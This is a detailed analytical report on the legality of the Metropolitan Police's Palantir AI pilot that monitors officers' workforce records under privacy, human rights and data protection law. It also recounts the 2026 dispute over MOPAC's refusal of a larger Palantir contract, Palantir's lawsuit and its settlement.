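By early December 2026 no court had ruled on the monitoring, and there was no public record that the Federation had sent a letter before claim (the formal warning that normally precedes a lawsuit), started a case or reached a settlement. It may have sent a letter privately, since neither side has to publish one. Lennox (2026) reported in *Union Mulls Legal Action As Met Deploys AI To Track Officers*, on the day of the Federation's statement, that the Federation was considering legal action. Palantir brought a separate claim, which it settled in October, but Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal* describes that as a contract dispute with MOPAC, unrelated to officers' privacy.

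Anyone who wants a judicial review, in which the High Court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, must apply promptly and within three months at most. That period ended in July for the April checks and in September for MOPAC's June decision to let the pilot continue. A court can extend the time, and a new decision about the pilot could start a new period. An ordinary human rights claim has a one-year limit, so officers flagged in April have until about April 2027. They would have to sue themselves, because only victims of a breach can bring a claim under the Human Rights Act. The Federation could pay for the case, and it could probably have challenged the pilot in its own name on data protection grounds.

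### Private life at work

In an Article 8 case, a court asks whether the monitoring interfered with someone's private life, whether the interference had a proper basis in law, and whether it was proportionate to a legitimate aim such as preventing crime.

Communications on work equipment can be private, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *Halford v United Kingdom* in 1997. Alison Halford, an assistant chief constable in Merseyside, was suing over sex discrimination and believed that colleagues were listening to her office calls to gather material against her. The court rejected the government's argument that she could not expect privacy on an office phone. Nobody had warned her that the force might intercept her calls, and British law at the time did not regulate interception on an organisation's internal phone system.

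The leading case on workplace monitoring is *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). A company asked an engineer to open a messaging account for customer enquiries. It recorded everything he wrote for about a week, including intimate messages to his fiancée, and sacked him for using the account privately, which its rules banned. The court held that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing. It found a violation because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the company told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring, whether it had a good enough reason to read the messages themselves, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

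Police officers may have less protection than an engineer. In *BC v Chief Constable of the Police Service of Scotland* (2020), investigators looking into a sexual offence found WhatsApp groups in which officers had exchanged sexist, racist and homophobic messages on their own phones. Scotland's appeal court allowed the force to use the messages in misconduct proceedings. It held that the officers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them, because constables accept standards that also apply off duty. An English court would not have to follow the decision but would probably take it seriously. The decision does not give forces general permission to search, since the investigators came across the messages during a criminal inquiry.

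How far the Met's monitoring intrudes on private life depends on which records it uses. A roster entry reveals little, but a sickness record can reveal a breakdown or a miscarriage, and European human rights judges have long given medical information strong protection. Combining records can itself affect privacy. In a 2015 case about a peace campaigner whom police had recorded at demonstrations, the Supreme Court accepted that systematically collecting and keeping information can interfere with private life even when the information is public. The Met's reply that it "already lawfully" holds the data therefore doesn't fully answer the privacy concern, though using existing data is a less serious interference than secretly gathering new information.

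### The legal basis

An interference must have a basis in law, and the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee roughly how an authority will use its power. No British statute deals specifically with using AI to analyse a police workforce's records. Benali Hamdache, the Green Assembly member, complained to Jaffer in December that AI in policing lacked a legislative framework. The lack of a specific statute does not make the monitoring illegal, because the police can often rely on general powers.

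The Met has wide general powers, and McKendrick (2026) set out the main ones in *BB, R (on the application of) v The Commissioner of Police*, a separate dispute about disappearing WhatsApp messages on Met phones. The Commissioner has "direction and control" of the force and may do anything "conducive or incidental" to his functions. Regulations made in 2018 also let organisations monitor communications on their own systems, for purposes such as detecting crime or checking that people follow the rules, provided they make all reasonable efforts to warn users. The Met warned staff not to expect privacy, which helps its case, at least for emails and messages. It is less clear that regulations about communications would cover records of a phone's location when it was not being used.

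In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. The court accepted that the force could use the technology under its ordinary powers, but found that its policies left individual officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.

The Met has a more recent case in its favour. Six days before the Federation's statement, the High Court rejected two claimants' challenge to the facial recognition policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, according to the court's summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The claimants had argued that the policy left too much to officers' discretion (CMS, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*). The Met attributed its win to the policy's "clear, precise and effective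 safeguards" (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*).

The comparison with facial recognition may not help the Met much with the pilot. The facial recognition policy was public and listed the situations in which officers could use the cameras. The Met has published no similar document explaining which records Foundry can compare, what justifies a flag, or who can see the results. A detailed internal policy might help the Met defend the pilot on this point, but its data protection officer was still asking for a clear policy on data handling at the end of March. The lack of a published policy is probably one of the Federation's stronger arguments.

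A force usually needs an authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to watch someone covertly as part of a police investigation. Professor Fraser Sampson, a former commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, asked whether covert monitoring of a force's own rule-breakers counts as "policing" (Sampson, in *Police use of AI ‘outrageous and unforgivable privacy invasion’*). In 2006 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, considered a similar question about a force that had hired private detectives to film a retired sergeant it suspected of exaggerating an injury. The tribunal decided that this part of the Act covers a force's policing functions but not things it does as any employer might. On that reasoning, the Met needed no such authorisation to check office attendance but might need one to follow a particular officer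 suspected of rape, although Article 8 applies in both cases.

### Whether it was proportionate

British courts usually judge proportionality with four questions from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on an Iranian bank:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the aim well enough?
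4. Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The Met would easily pass the first question. After Wayne Couzens and Charing Cross, few judges would doubt that finding dangerous or corrupt officers is important. The other answers depend on the data, as the Met recognised in the *Bank Mellat* analysis in its own assessment. Computer Weekly quotes the Met as finding that analysing relevant data "may be rationally connected" to preventing misconduct, but that "transferring all data we hold" would not be, unless it could show why it needed each category.

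For example, Constable Reed edited the roster while on duty, changing a Sunday rest day to an overtime shift, although his pass had opened no Met door that Sunday. The Met can argue that looking for such edits is an ordinary audit of a pay record. Reed knows that the entry affects his pay and that others can see it. Relying on supervisors would be less intrusive but would not work when the supervisor is making the false entries, as Gary Waite did. The check reveals almost nothing about Reed's private life, and he can explain himself before anyone punishes him.

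Reed's lawyer would reply that the Met had no reason to suspect him. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a supermarket to film its checkout staff with hidden cameras. But the manager had found large unexplained losses, the filming lasted ten days, and the cameras covered an area open to customers. The judges warned that a slight suspicion would not justify covert filming. The Met had combined the records of tens of thousands of people for months. Reed could add that the Met issued his pass to keep buildings secure and never told him it would use the pass to check his overtime.

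The Met would very likely win a legal challenge to the monitoring. A database query about working hours is much less intrusive than a hidden camera that films someone all day, and a court would probably give more weight to what the Met learned about each person than to how many people it checked. Reed's strongest complaint is the lack of notice, which the Met could have fixed with one clear email. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has also treated this kind of check as fairly mild. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record staff attendance, partly because ID cards or fobs would have been enough.

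The Met would find it much harder to defend recording a work phone's location on an officer's rest day. There is no evidence that it used such data in April. But suppose Reed takes his work phone home on Friday, and the software records its position every ten minutes until Monday.

The Met's lawyers could point out that it owns the phone, had warned Reed to expect monitoring, and let him switch the phone off. An officer who abuses his position for sex may well visit a vulnerable victim on a day off, and location records could show the visit. They could also cite *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v Portugal* (2022). A Portuguese drug company had put a GPS tracker in a salesman's company car, told him about it, and tracked the car 24 hours a day. The company sacked him after finding that he had misreported his mileage. The European court found no violation of his rights.

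But the judges split four to three, and the Portuguese appeal court had accepted only the tracker's mileage data, refusing to let the company use the tracker to judge the man's working hours. Tracking a phone also reveals more than tracking a car. It could show that Reed spent Saturday morning at a fertility clinic and Saturday night at an address that isn't his, and it records something about whoever was with him. The Met also has less intrusive options, such as recording location only during rostered hours. If it is worried about lost phones, it could locate a phone after someone reports it missing.

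Tracking every officer's phone on rest days would therefore probably fail the third and fourth questions, but tracking one officer after a credible allegation of sexual abuse could well pass, with proper authorisation.

The number of phones the Met monitors and how long it keeps the records also matter. A detective sergeant told the court in the WhatsApp case that the monitoring software, which the judgment calls App X, was active on 94% of Met devices by January 2026, up from about 14% in December 2023. The Met keeps the data for two years and, according to McKendrick, wants to extend this to six. The evidence does not establish whether App X records location. If it does, six years of weekend locations would show where an officer lived, worshipped and sought treatment, and who they had relationships with.

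### Which data protection rules apply

The Met may find the monitoring harder to defend under data protection law than under Article 8, because data protection law imposes specific duties and the Met recorded how far it had met them.

The rules depend on why the Met is using the data. For discipline, attendance and welfare, it must follow the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), like any other employer. When it uses data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies instead. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS Privacy Notice* (2019) draws the same distinction and describes the "overwhelming majority" of the force's data as law enforcement material. Data used to identify superintendents who work from home too much won't fall into that category.

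A search can move from one set of rules to the other. If an analyst checks Reed's overtime for breaches of policy, the UK GDPR applies. If an investigator then suspects fraud and opens a criminal inquiry, Part 3 applies to that inquiry. The rules for an "always on" tool that looks for every kind of wrongdoing are less clear. The Met would probably have to satisfy both sets or separate the searches.

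Part 3 and the UK GDPR each have advantages for the Met. Part 3 makes it easier to withhold information from suspects, but it also requires automated systems to log who consulted, combined or disclosed personal data. As of the assessment's last update, the Met had not introduced access logging in Foundry. If investigators were using Foundry to look for crimes by then, the missing logs were probably a breach of Part 3. The UK GDPR has no equally specific rule about logs, but it requires appropriate security, which must be strong for a system that holds many health records and unproven allegations.

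Using law enforcement data to monitor officers also needs a legal basis. The pilot included information about custody and stop and search, much of which the police would have collected for law enforcement. Part 3 allows other uses of such data only if the law authorises them. The police conduct regulations probably authorise the Met to look at a custody record when investigating an allegation against an officer. It is harder to find a rule that authorises loading such records in bulk to look for misconduct that nobody has alleged.

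### What the Met wrote in its assessment

The answers in the table come from the copies seen by Computer Weekly and by Colbert and Chowdhury. The last row comes from the data protection officer's comments.

| Subject | What the Met or its officer wrote | What the UK GDPR requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the people affected | "Considered and not required" | Seek their views, or their representatives' views, where appropriate |
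| Purpose | The data is used for "additional purposes not originally specified" | A new purpose must be compatible with the old one or fall under an exception |
| Amount of data | "Sharing additional data" to support "more holistic views" | Use only what is adequate, relevant and necessary |
| Necessity | "Currently being assessed" | Assess this before the processing starts |
| End of the trial | "Not currently clear" what will happen to the data | The supplier's contract must provide for return or deletion |

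The answer on necessity looks the worst for the Met. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment, including whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, before the processing starts. The Met had been loading live data since December. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's assessment legally inadequate because the force had wrongly assumed that facial recognition did not infringe Article 8. The Met did recognise the issue, but a force that is still assessing whether it needs the data would struggle to persuade a judge that its assessment was complete. Colbert and Chowdhury add that, according to the document, only "some" of the data handling met legal standards.

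The answer about purpose sounds like an admission of wrongdoing but may not be one, because the law lets an organisation reuse data for a compatible purpose. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. Using a roster to check whether a shift took place is close to its original purpose, while using sickness records to look for corruption is much further from theirs. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, automatically treats processing that is necessary to detect or prevent crime as compatible. That would help the Met with suspected fraud, but not with missed hybrid working targets, which are not crimes. The Met could also argue that the law already authorises it to investigate breaches of professional ethics, which is another recognised exception.

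The Met's data protection officer saw a conflict between the amount of data and the principle of minimisation. The project team justified the amount by saying that the software and its planned uses were broad. This is a weak reason, because it bases the Met's need for data on what the product can do. A better reason might be that nobody can know which records are useful without trying them, though the Met could have tried them on a small sample with the names removed, or started with rosters and door records and added others once it had a specific use for them.

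The data protection officer also asked whether Palantir would delete the data after the trial, keep a copy, or train its models on it. If Palantir used the data for its own purposes, it would become legally responsible for that use and need its own lawful basis. There is no evidence that it planned to. The G-Cloud catalogue through which the Met bought the pilot has standard contract terms on data processing and on leaving a supplier, so the contract may already have answered the question. It is still worrying that the Met's data protection officer did not know the answer more than three months after the data sharing began.

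Computer Weekly asked the Met a second set of questions about the extra data, the unfinished controls, the risks of using an American supplier and what would happen to the data. The force replied that it was "not going to provide this level of detail". The Met may have good answers to some of these points, or may have dealt with them after March.

### Health records and automated decisions

Health data has extra legal protection, so the Met must meet one of a list of conditions to use it. One condition lets an employer use sickness records where employment law requires it, for instance to pay sick leave or make adjustments for a disability. Another covers work to protect the public from dishonesty, malpractice or unfitness, if asking for consent would defeat the purpose and there is a substantial public interest. The Met could plausibly rely on this second condition to compare the dates of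 Reed's sick leave with evidence that he was working at a gym. Searching everyone's sickness records for "adverse" patterns would be harder to justify, because the processing must be necessary and the Met has published no evidence that absence data helps to find corrupt officers.

The monitoring could also discriminate unlawfully if a rule repeatedly flagged a disabled officer for absences caused by the disability and the Met could not justify it. Public bodies must also consider how a policy will affect equality before adopting it. South Wales Police lost on this ground too in *Bridges*, because it had not properly checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The Met carried out an equality impact assessment for the pilot. Jukes wrote that the force sent it to MOPAC on 28 April, the day after the Federation's statement, with a redacted copy of the data protection assessment. Neither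 he nor the Met's public statements describe the equality assessment's findings.

The 2025 Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Until 5 February 2026, an organisation bound by the UK GDPR could make a significant decision about someone by computer alone only if the person explicitly consented, the law specifically authorised it, or a contract made it necessary. Now it can generally make such decisions if it tells the person, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health. The old rules applied to Foundry's first seven weeks of live data, and the new rules applied to the Met's week of checks.

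A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The Met says that its staff make the decisions, which is very likely true of misconduct investigations but less certain for the prevention notices. If the software listed 500 officers with suspicious roster edits and a member of staff approved the whole list in an afternoon without opening the individual records, a court might well find that nobody had been meaningfully involved. If that person had read each entry and called a sergeant about the odd ones, the decision would be human. The rules would also apply only if a notice was significant enough, which probably depends on whether it can affect an officer's vetting or promotion.

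Sampson worries about whether someone could realistically respond if their employer presented them with an analysis of every meeting, journey and call over the past year. He compares this to the position of the sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted using evidence from faulty accounting software. The comparison fits the April roster cases poorly, because an officer can ask to see the entry and explain it. It would fit better if the Met ever used a risk score made from dozens of records.

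### Telling officers and consulting the Federation

The Federation complains that the Met never informed it about Palantir's AI. This conflates a duty to tell each person how the Met will use their data with a duty to consult their association.

An organisation that wants to use data for a new purpose must first tell the people concerned. The data protection officer advised on 31 March 2026 that this duty applied to the pilot, and that the Met would also have to tell officers and staff its lawful basis for using the data.

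Exceptions allow the Met to withhold information to the extent that disclosure would be likely to hamper the detection of crime, or would hamper its work protecting the public from serious misconduct. The Met could therefore withhold the exact rule that detects a false roster entry. The exceptions would be hard to apply to the existence of the project, which the Met confirmed to journalists in February without any obvious harm to its investigations.

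The general privacy notice is also too vague to help the Met much. It mentions monitoring calls, texts and emails, and lists managing staff among the reasons for holding data. But it dates from 2019, so Reed could hardly have learned from it that the Met would compare his sick leave with his second job.

Apart from the unpublished intranet message, nothing public suggests that the Met followed the advice. Four weeks later, the Federation said many officers still did not know the full extent of the monitoring. Even an explanation sent on 1 April would have come more than three months late for the data already in Foundry. Unless an exception applied, the Met probably breached this duty.

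The duty to consult is much weaker. The UK GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people affected "or their representatives" when assessing a risky project, but only "where appropriate", and it allows for public interests and security. The ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers goes a little further. Employers should seek and record workers' views unless they have a good reason not to, and should monitor people covertly only in exceptional circumstances. The guidance isn't binding, but a court can take it into account.

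"Considered and not required" could therefore be a lawful answer if the Met had recorded a sensible reason, such as that corrupt officers might delete evidence. Computer Weekly reported no such reason, and the data protection officer's call for open communication suggests that they saw no need for secrecy. Consulting the Federation would have been an obvious way to learn about cancelled rest days or outdated second-job declarations before the software started flagging people.

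The Federation could also argue that the Met had promised to consult it or had always done so on such matters. Civil service unions used this argument in 1984, when the government banned them from the intelligence agency GCHQ without warning. The House of Lords agreed that past practice had entitled them to consultation, but held that national security outweighed that entitlement. The Federation has not publicly identified such a promise or practice. It would have a better chance if it argued that the Met failed to inform Federation members individually.

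### What the regulator has done

The ICO does not appear to have taken any public action over the pilot, though it has acted against the Met twice since April over other failures. In August it issued a reprimand and a legally binding enforcement notice. An officer had served unredacted papers that gave an alleged stalker his victim's new address and phone number, according to Police Professional's *ICO orders MPS to improve data protection after serious disclosure breaches* (2026). MLex's *UK police receive enforcement notice, reprimand over personal data disclosures* (2026) reports that another disclosure identified people linked to a high-profile criminal investigation. The ICO ordered the Met to improve its training, monitoring and governance.

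In October, the ICO issued the Met a second reprimand and enforcement notice over the force's use of an outside platform called Auror (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). Neither case shows that the Palantir pilot was unlawful, but they make it harder to assume that the Met's ordinary data protection practice would have made up for the gaps in the assessment.

There is no public evidence that the Met sent its Palantir assessment to the ICO, the data protection regulator. It had to do so only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards, but several of those safeguards were unfinished. In June 2023 the Met had sent the ICO a draft assessment for an earlier project, putting WhatsApp on police phones. The ICO raised concerns about deleting messages after 90 days and about the risks to people's rights. The Met could not resolve all of these concerns and went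 ahead on 1 September, more than a month before it formally signed off the assessment.

The Home Office said in answers published by Parallel Parliament that it does not monitor whether forces complete ethical reviews, and that it had issued no guidance on how the Met should govern the trial or how long it should keep the data.

An officer can ask the Met for a copy of the data it holds about them, with some exceptions for investigations. A freedom of information request is usually the wrong way to get it. In the ICO decision *Chief Constable Commissioner for the Metropolis (Metropolitan Police Service)* (2026), someone who believed the Met had monitored his email account asked for the form that would have authorised it. The Met first withheld the form and then released part of it, but he wanted a completed one. The ICO ruled only on whether he could see the form, not on whether any monitoring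 was lawful. Since 19 June 2026, officers have also been able to complain directly to the Met about its use of their data, and it must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days.

### What a court could order

If a judge found the monitoring unlawful, the mildest remedy would be a declaration, a formal statement that the Met had broken the law. The claimant in *Bridges* mainly won a declaration. The court could also cancel a decision, such as the one to load sickness records, or order the Met to delete certain data or stop using it. It would probably hesitate to shut down the whole system if a narrower order would solve the problem. In a judicial review, the court must normally refuse such orders if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The Met would argue that it would have run the pilot even if it had consulted everyone first.

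Winning a legal challenge would not automatically clear officers whom the Met had flagged. Civil courts can admit improperly obtained evidence. In *Jones v University of Warwick* (2003), the Court of Appeal allowed the use of film that an insurer's investigator had secretly shot after tricking her way into a claimant's home. A misconduct panel would have to consider fairness, but it would be reluctant to ignore reliable proof that an officer had sexually abused a victim just because a privacy notice was out of date. An officer might have a stronger case if the only evidence was a pattern of sick leave that the Met should never have analysed.

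Compensation would probably be modest. Courts award human rights damages only where necessary, and Halford received £10,000 after her own force apparently listened to her calls. Data protection law also allows compensation for distress. *Operation Fortress* (2026), the Metropolitan Police Federation's update on a separate data breach involving the Met and a company called Digital ID, warned members that proving a breach does not by itself entitle them to money. The Federation was waiting for the Supreme Court to decide *Farley v Equiniti*, a case about police pension statements sent to the wrong addresses. The court was due to hear it in October 2026, with a judgment expected late in the year or in early 2027. If the court makes it easier to claim for anxiety about misused data, a case on behalf of thousands of Met officers could be expensive for the force even if each received very little.

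## May to December 2026: the dispute over Palantir's contracts

By spring 2026 the Met was dealing with Palantir over two contracts. One was the pilot on its own workforce. The other, Unified Operational Analytics, was a proposed two-year deal worth about £50 million, mainly to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. In May MOPAC refused the larger deal, and in June it allowed the pilot to continue.

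The two overlapped because the larger deal would also have continued the staff monitoring. Jukes wrote that the pilot "would have been one part of" the new system, which would have kept the capabilities the Met had tested. Sir Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, told the London Assembly that the deal covered reforms to "culture and standards" as well as criminal investigations, according to Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026).

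| | Workforce pilot | Larger deal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding misconduct and other problems among officers and staff | Automating intelligence work and analysis of seized phones, and continuing the workforce monitoring |
| Price | £489,999, then £1,959,996 for a further year | About £25 million a year |
| Length | Two periods of about three months, then 12 months | One year, with an option for a second |
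| MOPAC's role | No approval needed at first; allowed the 12-month extension in June | Refused approval on 21 May |

### The £500,000 threshold

The pilot's published price was £10,001 below the £500,000 limit, so the Met could sign the contract without MOPAC's approval. Jukes complained that the limit was only 0.0125% of the Met's budget and was holding back reform. He wanted an independent review of the rules, which MOPAC last updated in 2016.

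The £489,999 almost certainly paid for three months, at about £163,000 a month. Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability* lists the later 12-month extension at £1,959,996, exactly four times as much. A four-month contract at the same rate would have cost about £653,000 and needed approval.

If the Met also paid that rate for the first three months of the pilot, it spent about £980,000 without MOPAC's approval. But Palantir may have charged less then, or nothing. Three months is an ordinary length for a trial, and there is no evidence that the Met chose it to avoid scrutiny. Still, MOPAC had no formal decision to make about software that analysed the records of about 50,000 people.

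The contract was due to end on 30 April. The Met reportedly extended it again, to 15 May, although Jukes did not mention this in his account of the pilot. On 12 June he wrote that MOPAC was still considering a request to continue for 12 months, so it is unclear what terms covered the weeks in between.

### How the Met chose Palantir for the larger deal

The Met's executive committee agreed the investment case in principle on 31 March. Ten days later it conditionally approved a contract with a single supplier. The Met had used Back Office Software 2, a list of pre-approved suppliers run by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body. Met staff compared the listed suppliers on paper and found only one that could meet the requirements.

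The first version of the pilot was not due until 1 April, so the Met backed a purchase of up to £50 million before its investigators had used the finished product. It also chose the supplier before announcing any results. Jukes justified this by saying the pilot had shown how quickly Palantir could join up old systems. That is an achievement, but it is little evidence that the software would save time in a murder investigation.

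Jukes also wrote that the Met had been "ambitious in designing the requirements" for the larger system because of the pilot. So a trial with one company helped to shape requirements that only that company could meet, though the Met may honestly have wanted more of what it had just seen working. Comparing suppliers on paper against such requirements is a weak test of the market, because a rival that could do most of the job for half the price would probably fail.

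### MOPAC's refusal on 21 May

Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the Deputy Mayor for Policing, refused the larger deal in a public letter to Rowley. She wrote that the Met had not submitted its procurement strategy for her approval, which she called "a clear and serious breach of the applicable procedural requirements". She added that the Met had not reasonably tested the market or shown value for money, and that it probably could not afford around £25 million a year without harming other budgets. According to Newswav's *Met Police warns of reduced officer numbers after mayor blocks Palantir deal*, MOPAC said it had "specifically emphasised" to the Met that the strategy needed approval.

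The requirement came from MOPAC's own scheme of delegation, which sets out the decisions the Met can take alone. Jukes objected that the public might think the Met had broken the law. He listed more than two months of contact: the Met had sent MOPAC papers on 2 April, briefed Comer-Schwartz on 8 April and answered 49 further questions in May. A MOPAC representative had also attended the 31 March meeting and had not objected when the Met decided to seek approval while the purchase went ahead.

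Jukes's complaint about that silence was fair, since an early objection could have saved several weeks. But MOPAC's representative did raise concerns about the pace on 10 April, and Jukes did not claim that MOPAC had ever approved the strategy. MOPAC was probably right that the Met had broken the rule, because telling an overseer about a purchase is different from getting its permission first. Jukes conceded "a mismatch in expectations".

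### The Met's warning about lost posts

The Met called the refusal "disappointing" and warned that without new technology it would have to cut officer numbers. In June Rowley told Sky News that the force would lose 1,150 people that year and that 500 to 700 would now come from frontline services. He said London would be "less safe" at the end of the year than it would otherwise have been (Wood, 2026, *Met chief says London will be ‘less safe’*).

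Jukes's letter shows that the budget already required all 1,150 losses, which Wood presented as a result of the refusal. The Met had expected to make about 500 of the cuts by using the new software to automate office work. Without the software, it planned to make those cuts in frontline services instead.

The Met made a plausible case for the technology. Jukes said that searching 50 intelligence reports for about 50 people took ten staff around eight hours, and would take one person an hour with the technology. Analysing a seized phone would take two hours instead of 48, which could reduce the backlog in investigations of violence against women.

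He projected savings of £27.3 million in the first year and £48.2 million in the second. After paying Palantir, the Met would have been about £25 million better off, but more than £20 million of that would have come in the second year. If the savings had been a third lower than projected, they would only just have covered the cost of the deal. The pilot's first version arrived about two months late at best, and a three-month delay in the larger project could have eliminated the first year's gain.

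City Hall could not properly check the warning about frontline posts either. Susan Hall (2026), the Conservative who chairs the Assembly's Police and Crime Committee, wrote on 13 July that Comer-Schwartz had seen only the headline areas for possible cuts, not the underlying data or detailed options. Hall asked for the full list and the assumptions behind the savings. She also asked whether anyone had considered the risk of legal challenges to work done with the new system.

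### Palantir's claim about its "values and ethics"

Khan had said on 21 May that procurement law "prevents us from picking and choosing suppliers" and limits the grounds for excluding them. But before the refusal his spokesperson had said that, as a general point, the Mayor would be concerned about public money supporting firms that "act contrary to London's values", and Palantir used that remark against him.

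Palantir's lawyers sent MOPAC a formal warning of legal action in June, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Palantir moves to sue Mayor of London over blocked Met AI contract*. The company then began a High Court claim, arguing that MOPAC had unlawfully taken its "values and ethics" into account. MOPAC denied this and told the court it had blocked the contract because the Met had not obtained approval for its strategy and had spoken to only one supplier. On 9 July the judge set a trial for January 2027 and rejected Palantir's request for an earlier one, according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026).

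There was some evidence for Palantir's suspicion. City Hall sources had told journalists that the case raised a wider question about whether public bodies should consider ethics when choosing suppliers. *Whose ethics are they anyway?*, a July commentary in Police Professional, suggested that the procedural failure gave Khan a legitimate way to act on a decision that may have had more to do with values. MOPAC might have disliked Palantir and still had a good reason to refuse a £50 million contract that the Met had awarded without real competition.

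### The pilot gets another year

In late June, while Palantir was suing it, MOPAC allowed the Met to extend the workforce pilot for 12 months. Khan's spokesperson said the Met had to run a new procurement process, "open to a wide range of potential suppliers", and could keep the existing capability in the meantime. *Sadiq Khan Backtracks on Blocking Palantir From Met Contract* (Sheera, 2026) called this a reversal. That overstates the change, because MOPAC had never refused the pilot and the extension cost about 4% of the larger deal. The extension is still evidence against the idea that MOPAC would not deal with Palantir on principle, although by then the lawsuit gave MOPAC a reason to look even-handed.

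MOPAC had still accepted another contract without competition. Mercell's *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*, a notice dated 20 July, shows that the Met awarded the extension directly to Palantir through Back Office Software 2, the list it had also used for the refused deal.

Critics of cheap trials expect them to lead to lock-in, in which a public body comes to depend on a product it tried at a low price, and stopping then seems more expensive than continuing. NHS England paid Palantir £1 for its first work on a Covid-19 data store in 2020, then agreed a two-year contract worth about £23 million later that year. By the time NHS England ran a competition for the £330 million platform, Palantir knew the organisation's data and staff well.

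The Met had tried to limit the risk in the larger deal by committing to only one year at a time, so that it could test the market again as other suppliers developed. Jukes said that still too few companies had secure British data centres and engineers in the UK, but that American competitors were starting to arrive. The pilot's monthly price stayed the same in the extension, so there is no sign yet that Palantir has exploited the Met's dependence on it, though switching supplier would be a harder test.

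### The October settlement

Palantir and MOPAC settled on 14 October, about three months before the trial. Prinsley (2026), in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’*, reported these terms from their joint statement:

- MOPAC confirmed that its refusal "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics".
- It accepted that reporting of the spokesperson's earlier remark could have given the wrong impression, and said it was happy to correct this.
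- It said it had never had a policy against contracting with Palantir, which was free to compete for the new contract.
- Both sides withdrew their allegations.

The refusal of Palantir's £50 million contract stood. Khan separately praised Palantir's "significant contribution to jobs and investment" in London. Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party who had recently become a senior vice-president at Palantir, said he was pleased that MOPAC had corrected the impression.

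Prinsley described this as Khan backing down. Khan did retreat from the suggestion that Palantir's values had mattered, but MOPAC still maintained, as it had in court, that its reasons were procedural. No judge decided whether that was true. The case reportedly cost taxpayers up to £3.3 million, well above the price of another year of the pilot, though Prinsley did not explain what the figure included.

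### The December hearing and public trust

In November, Novara Media's *Ex-Met Police Boss Works As Paid Advisor for Palantir* (2026) relayed a Bureau of Investigative Journalism report that Cressida Dick, the Met's Commissioner until 2022, had been advising Palantir since September 2025. Dick said she had never lobbied for the company or introduced it to any of her contacts.

Palantir's Louis Mosley appeared before the Assembly's Police and Crime Committee on 2 December. He confirmed that the workforce pilot was still running and answered questions about a 22-point manifesto by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who had written that some cultures "remain dysfunctional and regressive". Mosley said the manifesto had no "material bearing" on the software's design and gave one individual's political views, not the company's. Benali Hamdache, the Green Assembly member, told Jaffer that Palantir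 should delete and disown the manifesto.

Mosley is probably right that Karp's opinions do not affect how Foundry compares a roster with a door record. The Met's analysts write the rules for these comparisons, or at least ought to approve them. But managers in the force already refer ethnic minority officers for misconduct more often, so an officer from a minority might reasonably trust the system less after reading the manifesto. The Met could answer that worry better than Mosley can by publishing its tests of whether the flags are fair to different groups.

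The public was also more doubtful about AI than the Met's figures on facial recognition and drones suggested. Jaffer cited June research by the Police Foundation, a think tank, which found that about eight in ten Londoners supported the police adopting new technology. But when researchers asked about police use of AI in general, 40% opposed it and 33% supported it. This somewhat supports the argument that the choice of supplier matters, although the question did not mention Palantir or the monitoring of officers.

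### What it meant for officers

The monitoring continued. Comer-Schwartz did not give officers' privacy as a reason for the refusal in May, and it played no part in the settlement. Her office already had a redacted copy of the pilot's impact assessment, so it had at least some of the evidence about the pilot's unfinished controls. Jukes noted that her letter did not mention data protection and presumed that she was satisfied on that point. When MOPAC allowed the extension, it publicly required the Met to hold a competition but announced no conditions about consulting the Federation, informing officers or logging who looked at their records.

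The new competition was at an early stage in December. The Met announced it on 1 September under the same name as the refused deal. It briefed potential suppliers on 1 October at a fully booked event closed to the press, according to techUK's *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026), and planned to collect their written answers that month. In September, an Assembly motion also called for more investment in British alternatives to large overseas suppliers, according to London Assembly's *After Palantir, Assembly calls for greater investment in British businesses* (2026).

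The Metropolitan Police (2026) expects to invite bids on 29 January 2027 and to start the contract on 1 July. It would run for two years, with possible extensions to June 2032. Jukes had wanted the whole process to take no more than three months, so the Met has lost a lot of time by its own standard, but it should learn whether £25 million a year was a reasonable price. Novara Media reported that Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire police had together agreed to pay Palantir £10 million over five years, although those forces are much smaller and may be buying less.

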